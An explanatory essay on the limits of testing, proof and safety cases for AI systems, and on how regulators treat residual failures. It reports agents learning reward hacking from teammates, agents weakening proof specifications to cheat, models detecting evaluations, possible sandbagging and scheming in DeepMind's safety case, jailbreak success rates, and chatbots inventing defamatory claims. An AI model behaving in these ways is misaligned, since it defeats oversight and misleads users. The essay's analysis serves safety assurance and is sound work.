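The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations involves a suicidal teenager and that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of them. The overall rate is one in a million, but a test that leaves these conversations out will never find a failure. The developer would do better to test 300 conversations of this kind. If none failed, the upper bound would be 1% for these conversations and one in a million overall. A random sample of all conversations would need to be 10,000 times as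 large to give the same overall bound. The result depends on the developer knowing how common such conversations are and being able to imitate them well.

It is also hard to reproduce in testing the other agents that an AI agent will work with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tested agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often a team of them would cheat.

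Other users deliberately look for failures. In a public contest that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November 2026, people tried to get past the safeguards of 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At 0.3%, someone making independent attempts would have a 50% chance of at least one success within about 230 attempts, and a skilled attacker also learns from each failure. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants Gray Swan lists ever succeeded, so a developer who had recruited only the other 3,329 would have recorded no failures.

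A clean test also applies only to the version that the developer tested. If a chatbot fails once in 3 million conversations and the developer retrains it to remove the fault, the count has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be running the software for a long time without a failure. Customers may not choose when to change models. Before Kelly and colleagues began their evaluation, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Changing a setting can also alter the results. When the researchers reduced how much Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned before answering, the share of groups it got entirely right fell from 68% to 35%.

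Somebody also has to decide whether each test was a failure. At one minute each, reading 3 million conversations would take a person about 25 years of full-time work, so developers use AI models as graders. If a grader misses a random 20% of failures, the developer can compensate by running 3.75 million tests instead of 3 million, but more tests will not help if the grader never recognises a certain kind of failure. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to detect cheating and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but acknowledges that its tool could have overlooked others.

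False alarms are also a problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a second model judged that the grader might have wrongly marked down about 0.3% of all answers. This error rate hardly matters when models fail several per cent of the time. But at the same rate, 3 million faultless conversations would produce 9,000 false alarms, and people would have to read them all to find out whether any were real failures. Littlewood and Strigini foresaw this difficulty in 2011, noting that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt could shift to whether the test equipment and the method of judging results were trustworthy.

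Finally, a system may behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Its engineers intended this, but training could produce a similar effect in an AI model by accident. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This does not prove that models behave better during tests. If one did, 3 million tests without a failure would reveal very little about how it behaves with the public.

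### Levy and Perl's certificate

The certificate that Levy and Perl proposed in April 2026 is an attempt to bound a failure rate without waiting for failures. Their method measures how close a system comes to a wrong answer, and estimates from this how often it would actually give one. For software that recognises pedestrians, it works roughly as follows:

1. A public authority fixes the acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions to cover, such as different amounts of glare.
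2. Engineers take a picture in which the software correctly recognises a pedestrian, and create many random variations of it within that range.
3. For each variation, they record the highest confidence that the software gives to any wrong answer.
4. They check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, rescaling them if necessary, and use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
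5. They repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error. The software passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency braking system. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three causes of error (glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise), weighted by how often a car would encounter each. They describe this as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate.

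The limit they chose is probably out of reach. For the sampling margin they use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. To get a margin of t with 99% confidence, the number of pictures must be at least

ln(100) / (2t²).

If t is one in a billion, this comes to about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures. At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. The test is much more practical for common failures. If the limit were 1% and the software's measured rate 0.5%, about 92,000 pictures would be enough.

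The method also depends heavily on the scores following a normal distribution. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion event is six standard deviations from the average. A sample of a few thousand scores will almost never contain one, so engineers cannot check whether the curve is right that far out. Real facial age estimation software made many more large errors than a normal curve predicted. For language models, Levy and Perl report that the scores often fail the test for normality when the variations are random typing errors. When that happens, engineers have to narrow the range of conditions or count failures exhaustively, which is rarely feasible. In one experiment with typing errors, the estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure. That is accurate enough to check a limit of 5%, but the error is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

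The certificate also has gaps in what it covers. The engineers start only from pictures that the software already classifies correctly, so the certificate does not account for pedestrians whom the software misses under perfect conditions. It also excludes deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which can lead engineers to certify an unsafe system.

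An authority could still use the certificate for errors common enough to measure, as long as the developer repeated the test after every significant update.

### The case for mathematical proof

A proof can cover every input in a defined range, including those no tester would think of and those an attacker would choose. It does not need a representative sample, and it leaves no 3/n uncertainty about the failure rate. Levy and Perl describe an early success in which researchers proved that a small neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions had specific safety properties.

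*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) makes the most developed case for this approach. It proposes requiring a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. The proposal does not insist on certainty in every case, because the proof could instead establish an upper limit on the probability of harm. It is most attractive for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because testing can't establish in advance that their failure rate is low enough, and learning the rate from experience would risk the catastrophe itself.

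One objection is that the networks are too large to verify. Verifying a neural network exactly is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, and today's language models are far larger. A developer can partly avoid this problem by proving something about a smaller program that controls what the model can do. For example, engineers could prove that a robot arm's controller will never move the arm faster than a certain speed, whatever commands an AI model sends it.

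The more fundamental objection is that a proof covers only what someone has formally specified. OpenAI could probably have proved that its software would never show erotic material to an account labelled as under 18. That proof would be useful because it would rule out a whole class of programming errors, but children could still see the material if the age-prediction model mistook them for adults. Proving that a chatbot never encourages a teenager to harm themselves is even harder, because nobody has a mathematical definition of encouragement that covers every conversation. A developer could prove something narrower, such as that the chatbot never uses certain banned phrases, but the chatbot could still encourage self-harm in other words.

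In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues for AI that is provably beneficial to people, but warns that a theorem is useful only if its assumptions are true in the real world. The designers of the 737 MAX's software could in principle have proved that it met its requirements, and the aircraft would still have been dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini note that, as of 2011, nobody was collecting evidence of how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. They would treat a proof as making it more probable, but not certain, that software is free of faults.

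### What AI-written proofs have changed

Until recently, a practical objection to formal proof was that it took experts a great deal of time. AI has weakened that objection considerably. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, and a proof in Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central problem in number theory. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof, so a reader can rely on the result without trusting the person or AI that wrote it. If AI can produce proofs this difficult, proving that a few thousand lines of access-control code work as specified should take much less expert time. A regulator could then reasonably expect such proofs where they used to require too much work.

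But making proofs easier to find does not make false statements provable. If a chatbot occasionally encourages self-harm, no AI can find a valid proof that it never does. A proof also needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. Mathematicians have one for the Riemann hypothesis, but developers and regulators are still arguing about what counts as harmful advice.

AI can also help to write specifications, but this creates a new risk. In Vaid's experiments, a third of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. An agent that has to produce a proof could cheat similarly, by weakening the specification until it was easy to prove. Lean would accept the result, because it checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. The developer and the regulator would still have to read the theorem and decide whether it describes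 the harm they want to prevent.

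## What happens when a system that was checked still fails

Neither tests nor proofs can rule out every failure, so a company can do everything a risk-based rule requires and still have a child get past its age check, or a chatbot give someone dangerous advice. Whether the company's earlier care protects it then depends on the law that the regulator or the injured person relies on. There are three possibilities:

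- the company has not broken the law if its precautions were adequate;
- the company is liable unless it proves a defence, usually that it took reasonable care;
- the company is liable however careful it was.

More than one of these can apply to the same failure. A bank that accepts a convincing forged passport may have complied with the rules on identity checks, which require only a reasonable belief about who the customer is. If the customer was under US sanctions, the bank can still owe a penalty.

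### When adequate care is enough

In July 2019 Bulgarians learned that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's computers. Personal data about more than six million people appeared on the internet, and hundreds of them sued. One, known in court papers as VB, sought about €510 in compensation for the fear that someone would misuse the data. A Bulgarian court rejected the claim, partly because VB had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

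VB appealed, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as C-340/21. The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", and in December 2023 the judges held that a successful hack does not by itself show that the security fell short. They reasoned that the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk, not for eliminating data breaches. A national court has to examine the actual precautions and compare them with the risks.

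The ruling was less favourable to companies on the burden of proof. The organisation holding the data must prove that its security was appropriate, which is sensible because a victim can't inspect its systems. An organisation with excellent security could therefore lose because its records are poor. It also can't escape liability just because criminals caused the breach, and a victim's fear of misuse can count as damage. If six million people had each won €510, the damages would have totalled about €3 billion.

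### When the company must prove a defence

Shops in England and Wales have a similar defence for a simpler age check. The Licensing Act 2003 makes it an offence to sell alcohol to anyone under 18. Sellers have a defence if they believed the customer was an adult and either they took all reasonable steps to find out or nobody could reasonably have suspected otherwise from the customer's appearance. Asking for ID counts as taking all reasonable steps if the ID shown would have convinced a reasonable person.

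A shop assistant who makes an underage sale is therefore not guilty if the customer showed an excellent forged ID, but is guilty if the customer was obviously 15 and the assistant didn't ask for ID. The prosecutor only has to prove the sale and the customer's age, and council officers can make this possible by sending in a volunteer whose age they know. A website regulator rarely has a proven failure like this, so it usually has to judge the age-check process.

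### When care is no defence

US sanctions law is stricter, because OFAC, the part of the US Treasury that enforces it, can impose a civil penalty on a company that did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was dealing with a sanctioned person. In 2019 Apple paid $466,912 to settle a case about SIS, a Slovenian software firm whose apps stayed in the App Store for about two years after OFAC sanctioned the firm. Apple checked its developers against the sanctions list, but its software failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list.

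OFAC still considers how good the company's compliance programme was when it sets the penalty, and its guidelines roughly halve the starting figure for a company that reports its own violation, as Apple did.

Product liability is also strict, so people don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but they do have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The EU's new directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of personal files.

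A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it keeps learning after sale, and the needs of the users it is meant for. If the purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm and arguably an age check, they also consider whether it failed to do so.

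Compliance with regulations helps a manufacturer much less than non-compliance hurts it. A court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If the product met every requirement, the court takes this into account but can still find a defect. Compliance is a complete defence only when a legal requirement caused the defect. The provider of a high-risk AI system could therefore judge a residual risk acceptable under the AI Act, convince the authorities, and still have to compensate anyone it injures.

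The manufacturer also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states can remove this defence. It will rarely help a chatbot developer, because researchers have known for years that chatbots sometimes give harmful advice. Skipping the tests would not help either, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew.

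It is less clear whether a chatbot's words can be a defect. The directive's recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that bad advice is information, and a claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida faced a similar question in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. This distinction seems workable for a missing age check, but it is much harder to apply to a model whose design shows only in what it writes.

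### What Ofcom has punished

British age-check rules require a company to use a highly effective check, so one child getting through does not prove a breach. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had introduced age checks or blocked British users. Ofcom had issued fines totalling £4.38 million to seven providers that ran 24 sites between them.

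In at least five of the seven cases, Ofcom complained that the provider had no age checks, not that its checks made too many errors. Ofcom (2026) fined another provider for the same reason in September. The table covers that case and five of the earlier ones.

| Provider | Fine over age checks | Fine over information requests | State of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8579 LLC | £1.35 million | £50,000 | None, and the failure was continuing at the time of the fine |
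| AVS Group | £1 million | £50,000 | None on some sites, a weak photo check on others |
| Kick Online | £800,000 | £30,000 | None at first, then an acceptable check before the final decision |
| Provider fined in September 2026 | £700,000 | £30,000 | None at first, then introduced |
| Provider of fapello.com | £600,000 | £30,000 | None; the site then blocked British users |
| First Time Videos | £80,000 | None | A button, and later a payment page |

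Ofcom also fined five of these six providers for ignoring its questions or answering them late. Most of the companies in the table therefore had no check and didn't cooperate, rather than trying to comply and narrowly failing.

Correcting the problem late reduces a fine but does not cancel it. Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, explains that Kick Online introduced a suitable method only after Ofcom's provisional decision, and still had to pay for the period before that. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Kick was fined less than 8579 because Kick had one main service and had fixed the problem, while 8579 had several services and had not fixed it. Ofcom also considers how far a company profited from the breach. When it fined First Time Videos, it explained that it takes a company's size and turnover into account too (Ofcom, 2026).

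Ofcom has a good reason to pursue services without checks first. It examined traffic to 58 pornography services and found that visits fell sharply at those that introduced checks in July 2025. Of the 17 services without checks, ten gained visitors, and one went from almost 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Fining companies with imperfect checks first would have penalised those that were already losing visitors by complying.

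AVS is the clearest case of a check that existed but was not good enough. On some of its 18 sites, AVS required users to upload a photograph, but the software had no liveness test. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* (2025) concluded that this method was not capable of being highly effective, since a child could upload a picture of an adult. Ofcom did not need to measure how many children had done so. Because this weakness was obvious in advance, the decision gives little guidance to a company whose check includes a liveness test and still lets through 5% of 17-year-olds.

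AVS later introduced acceptable checks on all 18 sites. Its penalties had reached £1,076,000 by February 2026, including £26,000 in daily fines. By 9 March the £1 million fine was overdue and Ofcom was considering how to recover it.

Ofcom has so far dealt with similar weaknesses at other companies privately, without fines. For example, four of the five social media services that put only their adult content behind a check used face estimation without a challenge age. AVS differed in two ways that probably mattered. Some of its sites had no checks, and it did not answer Ofcom's request for information.

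Ofcom's *Investigation into Duplanto Ltd’s compliance* ended without any finding, because the case was no longer a priority.

### Pornhub and TikTok

Two newer investigations concern whether the systems companies already have are good enough. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, introduced age checks in July 2025, then shut out most new British visitors in February 2026. Three months later, it said it would readmit unregistered users who verified their age through Apple's checks on iPhones and iPads (Figueiredo, 2026, *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks*). Ofcom responded that the website, not the device maker, had the duty to keep children out.

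Ofcom opened an investigation into Aylo on 23 September. It suspects that Aylo did too little testing and due diligence before introducing its new age verification process, according to *Ofcom launches investigation into Pornhub owner Aylo over age verification concerns* (Sugg, 2026). Ofcom is examining whether the process is highly effective and whether Aylo properly assessed children's access to the site before the change. Aylo could therefore be in breach for failing to assess that access properly, even if the process keeps nearly every child out.

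Ofcom will not examine how Apple runs its checks, so Aylo has to defend the accuracy of software it did not write and cannot change. The AVPA, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, argues that Pornhub does not appear to receive any verifiable signal from Apple that a particular visitor is an adult. If so, Pornhub would be relying on Apple's software to stop children before they reached the site, and would have no record of its own to show that the software had worked. The AVPA's members lose business if websites rely on Apple instead, but the objection is still serious because Ofcom expects a company to have evidence for its method.

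On the other hand, a check built into the device might be harder for a child to avoid by moving to another site. Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of children before and after Pornhub introduced its first checks. Among the five who visited pornography sites in both periods, visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. But one of them, a 14-year-old boy who had previously visited only Pornhub, later visited 25 pornography services. Five children are far too few to measure an effect, and the boy may not have seen pornography on all 25, but his case shows how a determined child can get around an effective check on one site by going to others.

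The other investigation, which Ofcom (2026) announced in July, concerns TikTok and follows Ofcom's doubts about age inference. A decision against TikTok could finally show how many missed children Ofcom considers too many, if Ofcom published the error rate. A decision about Pornhub is less likely to show this, because Ofcom could decide that case on the lack of testing.

### Australia's penalties

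Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s carries a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million. To obtain a penalty, the regulator, eSafety, has to persuade a court that the platform failed to take reasonable steps. A child who still has an account is evidence of that failure, but the platform can respond by showing what it did and why.

In its early work, eSafety concentrated on getting platforms to close or restrict children's accounts. Its best-known earlier penalty came in 2023, when it fined X, formerly Twitter, A$610,500 for not properly answering questions about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. X challenged the fine in court and lost. Regulators in both countries have thus found it easier to punish a company for not answering questions than to prove that its system makes too many errors.

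### False statements by chatbots

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and requires organisations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, the developer can argue that the law requires only reasonable steps, while the accused person can argue that the data should have been accurate in the first place.

The privacy group noyb has brought two well-known complaints against OpenAI. The first, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had given wrongly. OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date alone. The second, from March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, and included his real home town and the correct number of children.

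ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen after it began searching the web for information about people. noyb argued that the false data could still be inside the model. The change probably solved most of Holmen's practical problem, but it did not settle how often a model may invent facts about people before its developer breaks the GDPR.

In May 2024, a task force of EU privacy regulators accepted that ChatGPT's outputs are probabilistic and can be made up. It said that warning users about this was helpful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. It did not say what would be enough. If the regulators required every statement about a person to be true, no current language model could comply, and the only sure remedy would be to stop the model from discussing private individuals.

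An American court was more lenient about a similar error. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company, for reasons including that it warned users about mistakes and that Walters had not shown it to be careless. The same warning can therefore help defeat a claim in Georgia but be insufficient in the EU. The two laws have different purposes, since defamation law compensates people for damage to their reputation, while the GDPR also gives them a right to have data corrected.

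### The FTC's inquiries

The US has no general law on AI accuracy, so the FTC relies on its old power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena does not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

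The FTC treats failures differently under its unfairness power than under its deception power. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test allows some residual risk. The FTC has long taken the same view of data security. In 2014 it said that it did not require perfect security and that a breach alone did not prove a violation.

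Deception depends on what the company told its customers. A developer that advertises a chatbot as "safe for teenagers" can face a deception claim over a failure rate that would have been acceptable if it had published the rate. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Developers can reduce this risk at little expense by promising only what their tests support.

An investigation can be expensive even if it ends without a penalty. Anthropic has warned that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A company that expects to spend millions on lawyers after a failure has a reason to follow a stricter standard than the rule requires.

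### Why companies hear a demand for certainty

Most of these rules allow some failures, and Ofcom has mainly fined companies that had no real check. Yet companies often complain that regulators want certainty, partly because a precaution looks more obviously necessary in hindsight.

Kamin and Rachlinski measured hindsight bias in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They gave others much the same evidence, but added that the city had declined the precaution and a flood had followed. Of this second group, 57% found the city negligent. Telling volunteers to beware of hindsight made no significant difference. A company that correctly decided a precaution was not worth its cost could therefore lose in front of a jury that would have made the same decision beforehand.

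Hindsight should matter less in a case like Ofcom's against AVS than in a product liability claim, which always begins with an injury. In the AVS case, the weakness was visible in the design and nobody had to identify an injured child. Judges can limit the effect of hindsight by asking what precautions were appropriate to the risk, as the EU court did in C-340/21, but they still answer knowing that the hack happened.

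Publicity can make a low failure rate look worse. Suppose 100,000 children aged 12 take an age check that wrongly accepts 1% of them, so 1,000 get in. If each of those has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a news story, there is a 63% chance of at least one story. Few readers will learn that the check stopped 99,000 other children. Politicians may then ask why the company let any child in, and citing the 1% error rate is unlikely to satisfy them.

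The complaint is strongest for liability, since a company can satisfy its regulator and still have to pay when its product fails. But having to pay for failures doesn't mean having to prevent them all. Suppose a product causes ten injuries a year and each costs its manufacturer £100,000 in compensation. A safeguard that prevents half of them saves £500,000 a year, so it is worth buying at £300,000 a year but not at £2 million. Economists of law, including Steven Shavell, have used this argument to show that strict liability can encourage a sensible amount of care. Strict liability works less well if the damages are too small for anyone to sue over, or so large that the company would go bankrupt before paying them.

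Liability can also make a company reluctant to record its own error rate, because a claimant's lawyer might quote it in court. In Europe, failing to record it is usually a mistake. Under C-340/21, an organisation without records will struggle to prove that its security was appropriate. Under the new product liability directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply.

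## How to argue that an AI system is safe enough

A company's records protect it better if they also explain why the evidence supports its claims about the system. Engineers in industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power set out that explanation in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific claim about a system is true in a stated context. They call an assurance case about safety a safety case. A developer can write one for an AI system that sometimes fails, as long as the claim allows for those failures.

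### The parts of an assurance case

Every case starts with a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. "Our age check is robust" is too vague to qualify, but "Our age check passes at most 3% of 15-year-olds as adults" is either true or false, even though it describes a matter of degree.

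The context limits the claim to a particular version of the system, used by particular people in a particular way. Tests of a chatbot that can only write text, for example, are poor evidence about the same chatbot once it can generate images.

The argument connects the claim to the evidence, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones that are easier to check. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want each step to include any condition it depends on, which they call a side-claim. If developers argue that a chatbot is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list is complete.

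A developer also has to argue for what its evidence shows. It might report that testers posing as teenagers held 30,000 conversations with a chatbot and saw no erotic content. It could then conclude that the chatbot rarely writes erotica for teenagers, but that follows only if the testers behaved like teenagers.

A good case also records the evidence against it. Assurance engineers call a reason to doubt a case a defeater. The developer can refute a defeater, change the system, or weaken the claim until the doubt no longer matters. If a doubt remains, the developer has to explain why it is small enough to accept.

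Finally, the safety case should specify what would require it to be reviewed again. This matters more for AI than for a bridge, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues also note that another firm may update the model a company's product relies on, so even a careful safety case could describe a system the company no longer runs.

### How Assurance 2.0 judges confidence

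Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, sets a demanding standard that they call indefeasible confidence. The developer must have considered every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. This is less than certainty, since small doubts can remain if they wouldn't affect the decision.

Assessors examine the logic of the case, try to refute it, consider the remaining risks and, if it helps, estimate the probability that the claim is true. For the logic to be valid, the main claim must be true whenever the smaller claims and the side-claim are true. "The chatbot refused every request in our test, so it will rarely write erotica for minors" is invalid because minors may ask in other ways. If the developer adds the side-claim that the test requests were representative, the step becomes valid and assessors can try to refute that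 side-claim.

Assessors also weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a chatbot with a good filter passes a short test 90% of the time, but one with a poor filter passes 60% of the time. An assessor who thought good and poor filters equally likely before the test should raise the probability of a good filter only to 60% after a pass. Passing a test that poor filters nearly always fail would be much stronger evidence.

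This kind of reasoning helps explain how aviation regulators can approve software that nobody could test for a billion hours. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for n hours without failing has about a 50% chance of running for another n if nothing else is known about it. But if assessors have good grounds to be 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a critical failure. Regulators can also approve only the first few months of flying, for which 10,000 hours of testing might be enough, and extend the approval as experience accumulates. A chatbot developer can also release its system gradually, but it can't start with the same confidence because it already knows that chatbots have faults.

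### The dispute over multiplying probabilities

One way to put a number on confidence is to estimate the probability that each part of the argument is right and multiply the results. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a fragment of a case about whether an AI system would pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven parts. If c is the confidence in each part and the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires

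c^7 = 0.95,

so c has to be about 99.3%. A full case has many more parts. With 50 parts at 99.3% each, confidence in the whole would be only 70%.

Few people could justify 99.3% confidence in a prediction about how criminals will use a new model. Barrett and colleagues had language models simulate experts in a structured forecasting exercise to make the estimates reproducible. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and the models may share blind spots.

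Multiplication also treats every part of a case as another way the case could fail. Suppose a developer has two independent lines of evidence for the same claim, each 90% likely to be sound. If either is enough to support the claim, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%, but multiplying gives 81%. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplication, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend it for general use, because it gives very low figures for the main claim and largely ignores how the argument fits together. Their new method uses different formulas depending on how the parts support each other.

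Other formulas can make a bad case look good. Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, reviewed the proposed methods and found that they could produce implausible results. In one example, cutting confidence in the list of hazards from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from about 89% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would have rejected such a case on logical grounds before calculating any numbers. This reply works well for a figure of 0.01%, but it helps less at 70%, where assessors still have to decide whether a claim is certain enough to count as true.

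Avoiding numbers can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. It is probably sensible to use invented probabilities to find out which doubts matter most, but not to present the result as a measurement.

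A developer can also include a measurable probability in the claim itself. Barrett and colleagues contrast the strong claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the chance of harm above a certain size is at most a certain percentage. The developer can be more confident that the weaker claim is true.

### What AI developers have published

A safety case has to go further than a developer's safety framework and argue that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

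The scores are low partly because of the standard used, since AI companies have had much less time to develop their methods than airlines have. The study also graded written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Some gaps are still hard to excuse. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. A safety case written under such a framework could show that a company followed its own procedure, but not that the risk was below a defined limit.

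Developers also rely on several layers of safeguards, in training, at release and afterwards, so that one may work when another fails. Bengio and colleagues found that important evidence is missing about how well these safeguards work in real use, partly because developers release models so quickly. Layers help, but their failures may not be independent.

Google DeepMind has published an unusually explicit safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. By its reasoning, a scheming model could cause such harm only if it had a basic awareness of its own situation and could hide its actions as effectively as the most skilled humans can. DeepMind tested the model on tasks meant to stand in for these abilities and concluded that it fell short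 on them.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's case that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the stronger claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in actual use. DeepMind also had not proved that the model was not deliberately underperforming in the tests.

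The reviewers also disputed the idea that severe harm requires skilled concealment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send over four million orders in 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both cases were accidents. But they show that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

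The case also did not define severe harm or specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on release or had written it as research. If it was research, the reviewers' standard may have been too strict. DeepMind still deserves credit for publishing an argument that outsiders could criticise in detail. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR, the organisation behind the template for safety frameworks, has reviewed them.

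### Confirmation bias and paper safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she limits the term to an argument for why a system is safe. Someone whose job is to write such an argument will tend to look for evidence that supports it, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the problems Leveson has identified. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider this objection credible, though they reject some others because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project.

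A safety case can fail badly, as the loss of an RAF Nimrod shows. In September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Outside contractors had written a safety case concluding that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing the case, and very few of them knew it existed.

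Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He still considered safety cases invaluable when engineers use them properly, and recommended renaming them "risk cases". He agreed with two safety researchers that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. This change of wording would also help with AI, because the author would have to list the risks.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI can generate a coherent safety case without anyone understanding the system. They propose that the executive who approves a release should write a short case for their own understanding, including what they do not understand. Assessors could test it by asking the executive to explain the safety argument or predict what would happen if part of it failed. Nobody has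 yet tried these tests on a real decision-maker, but an executive who can't explain why a chatbot is safe shouldn't approve it.

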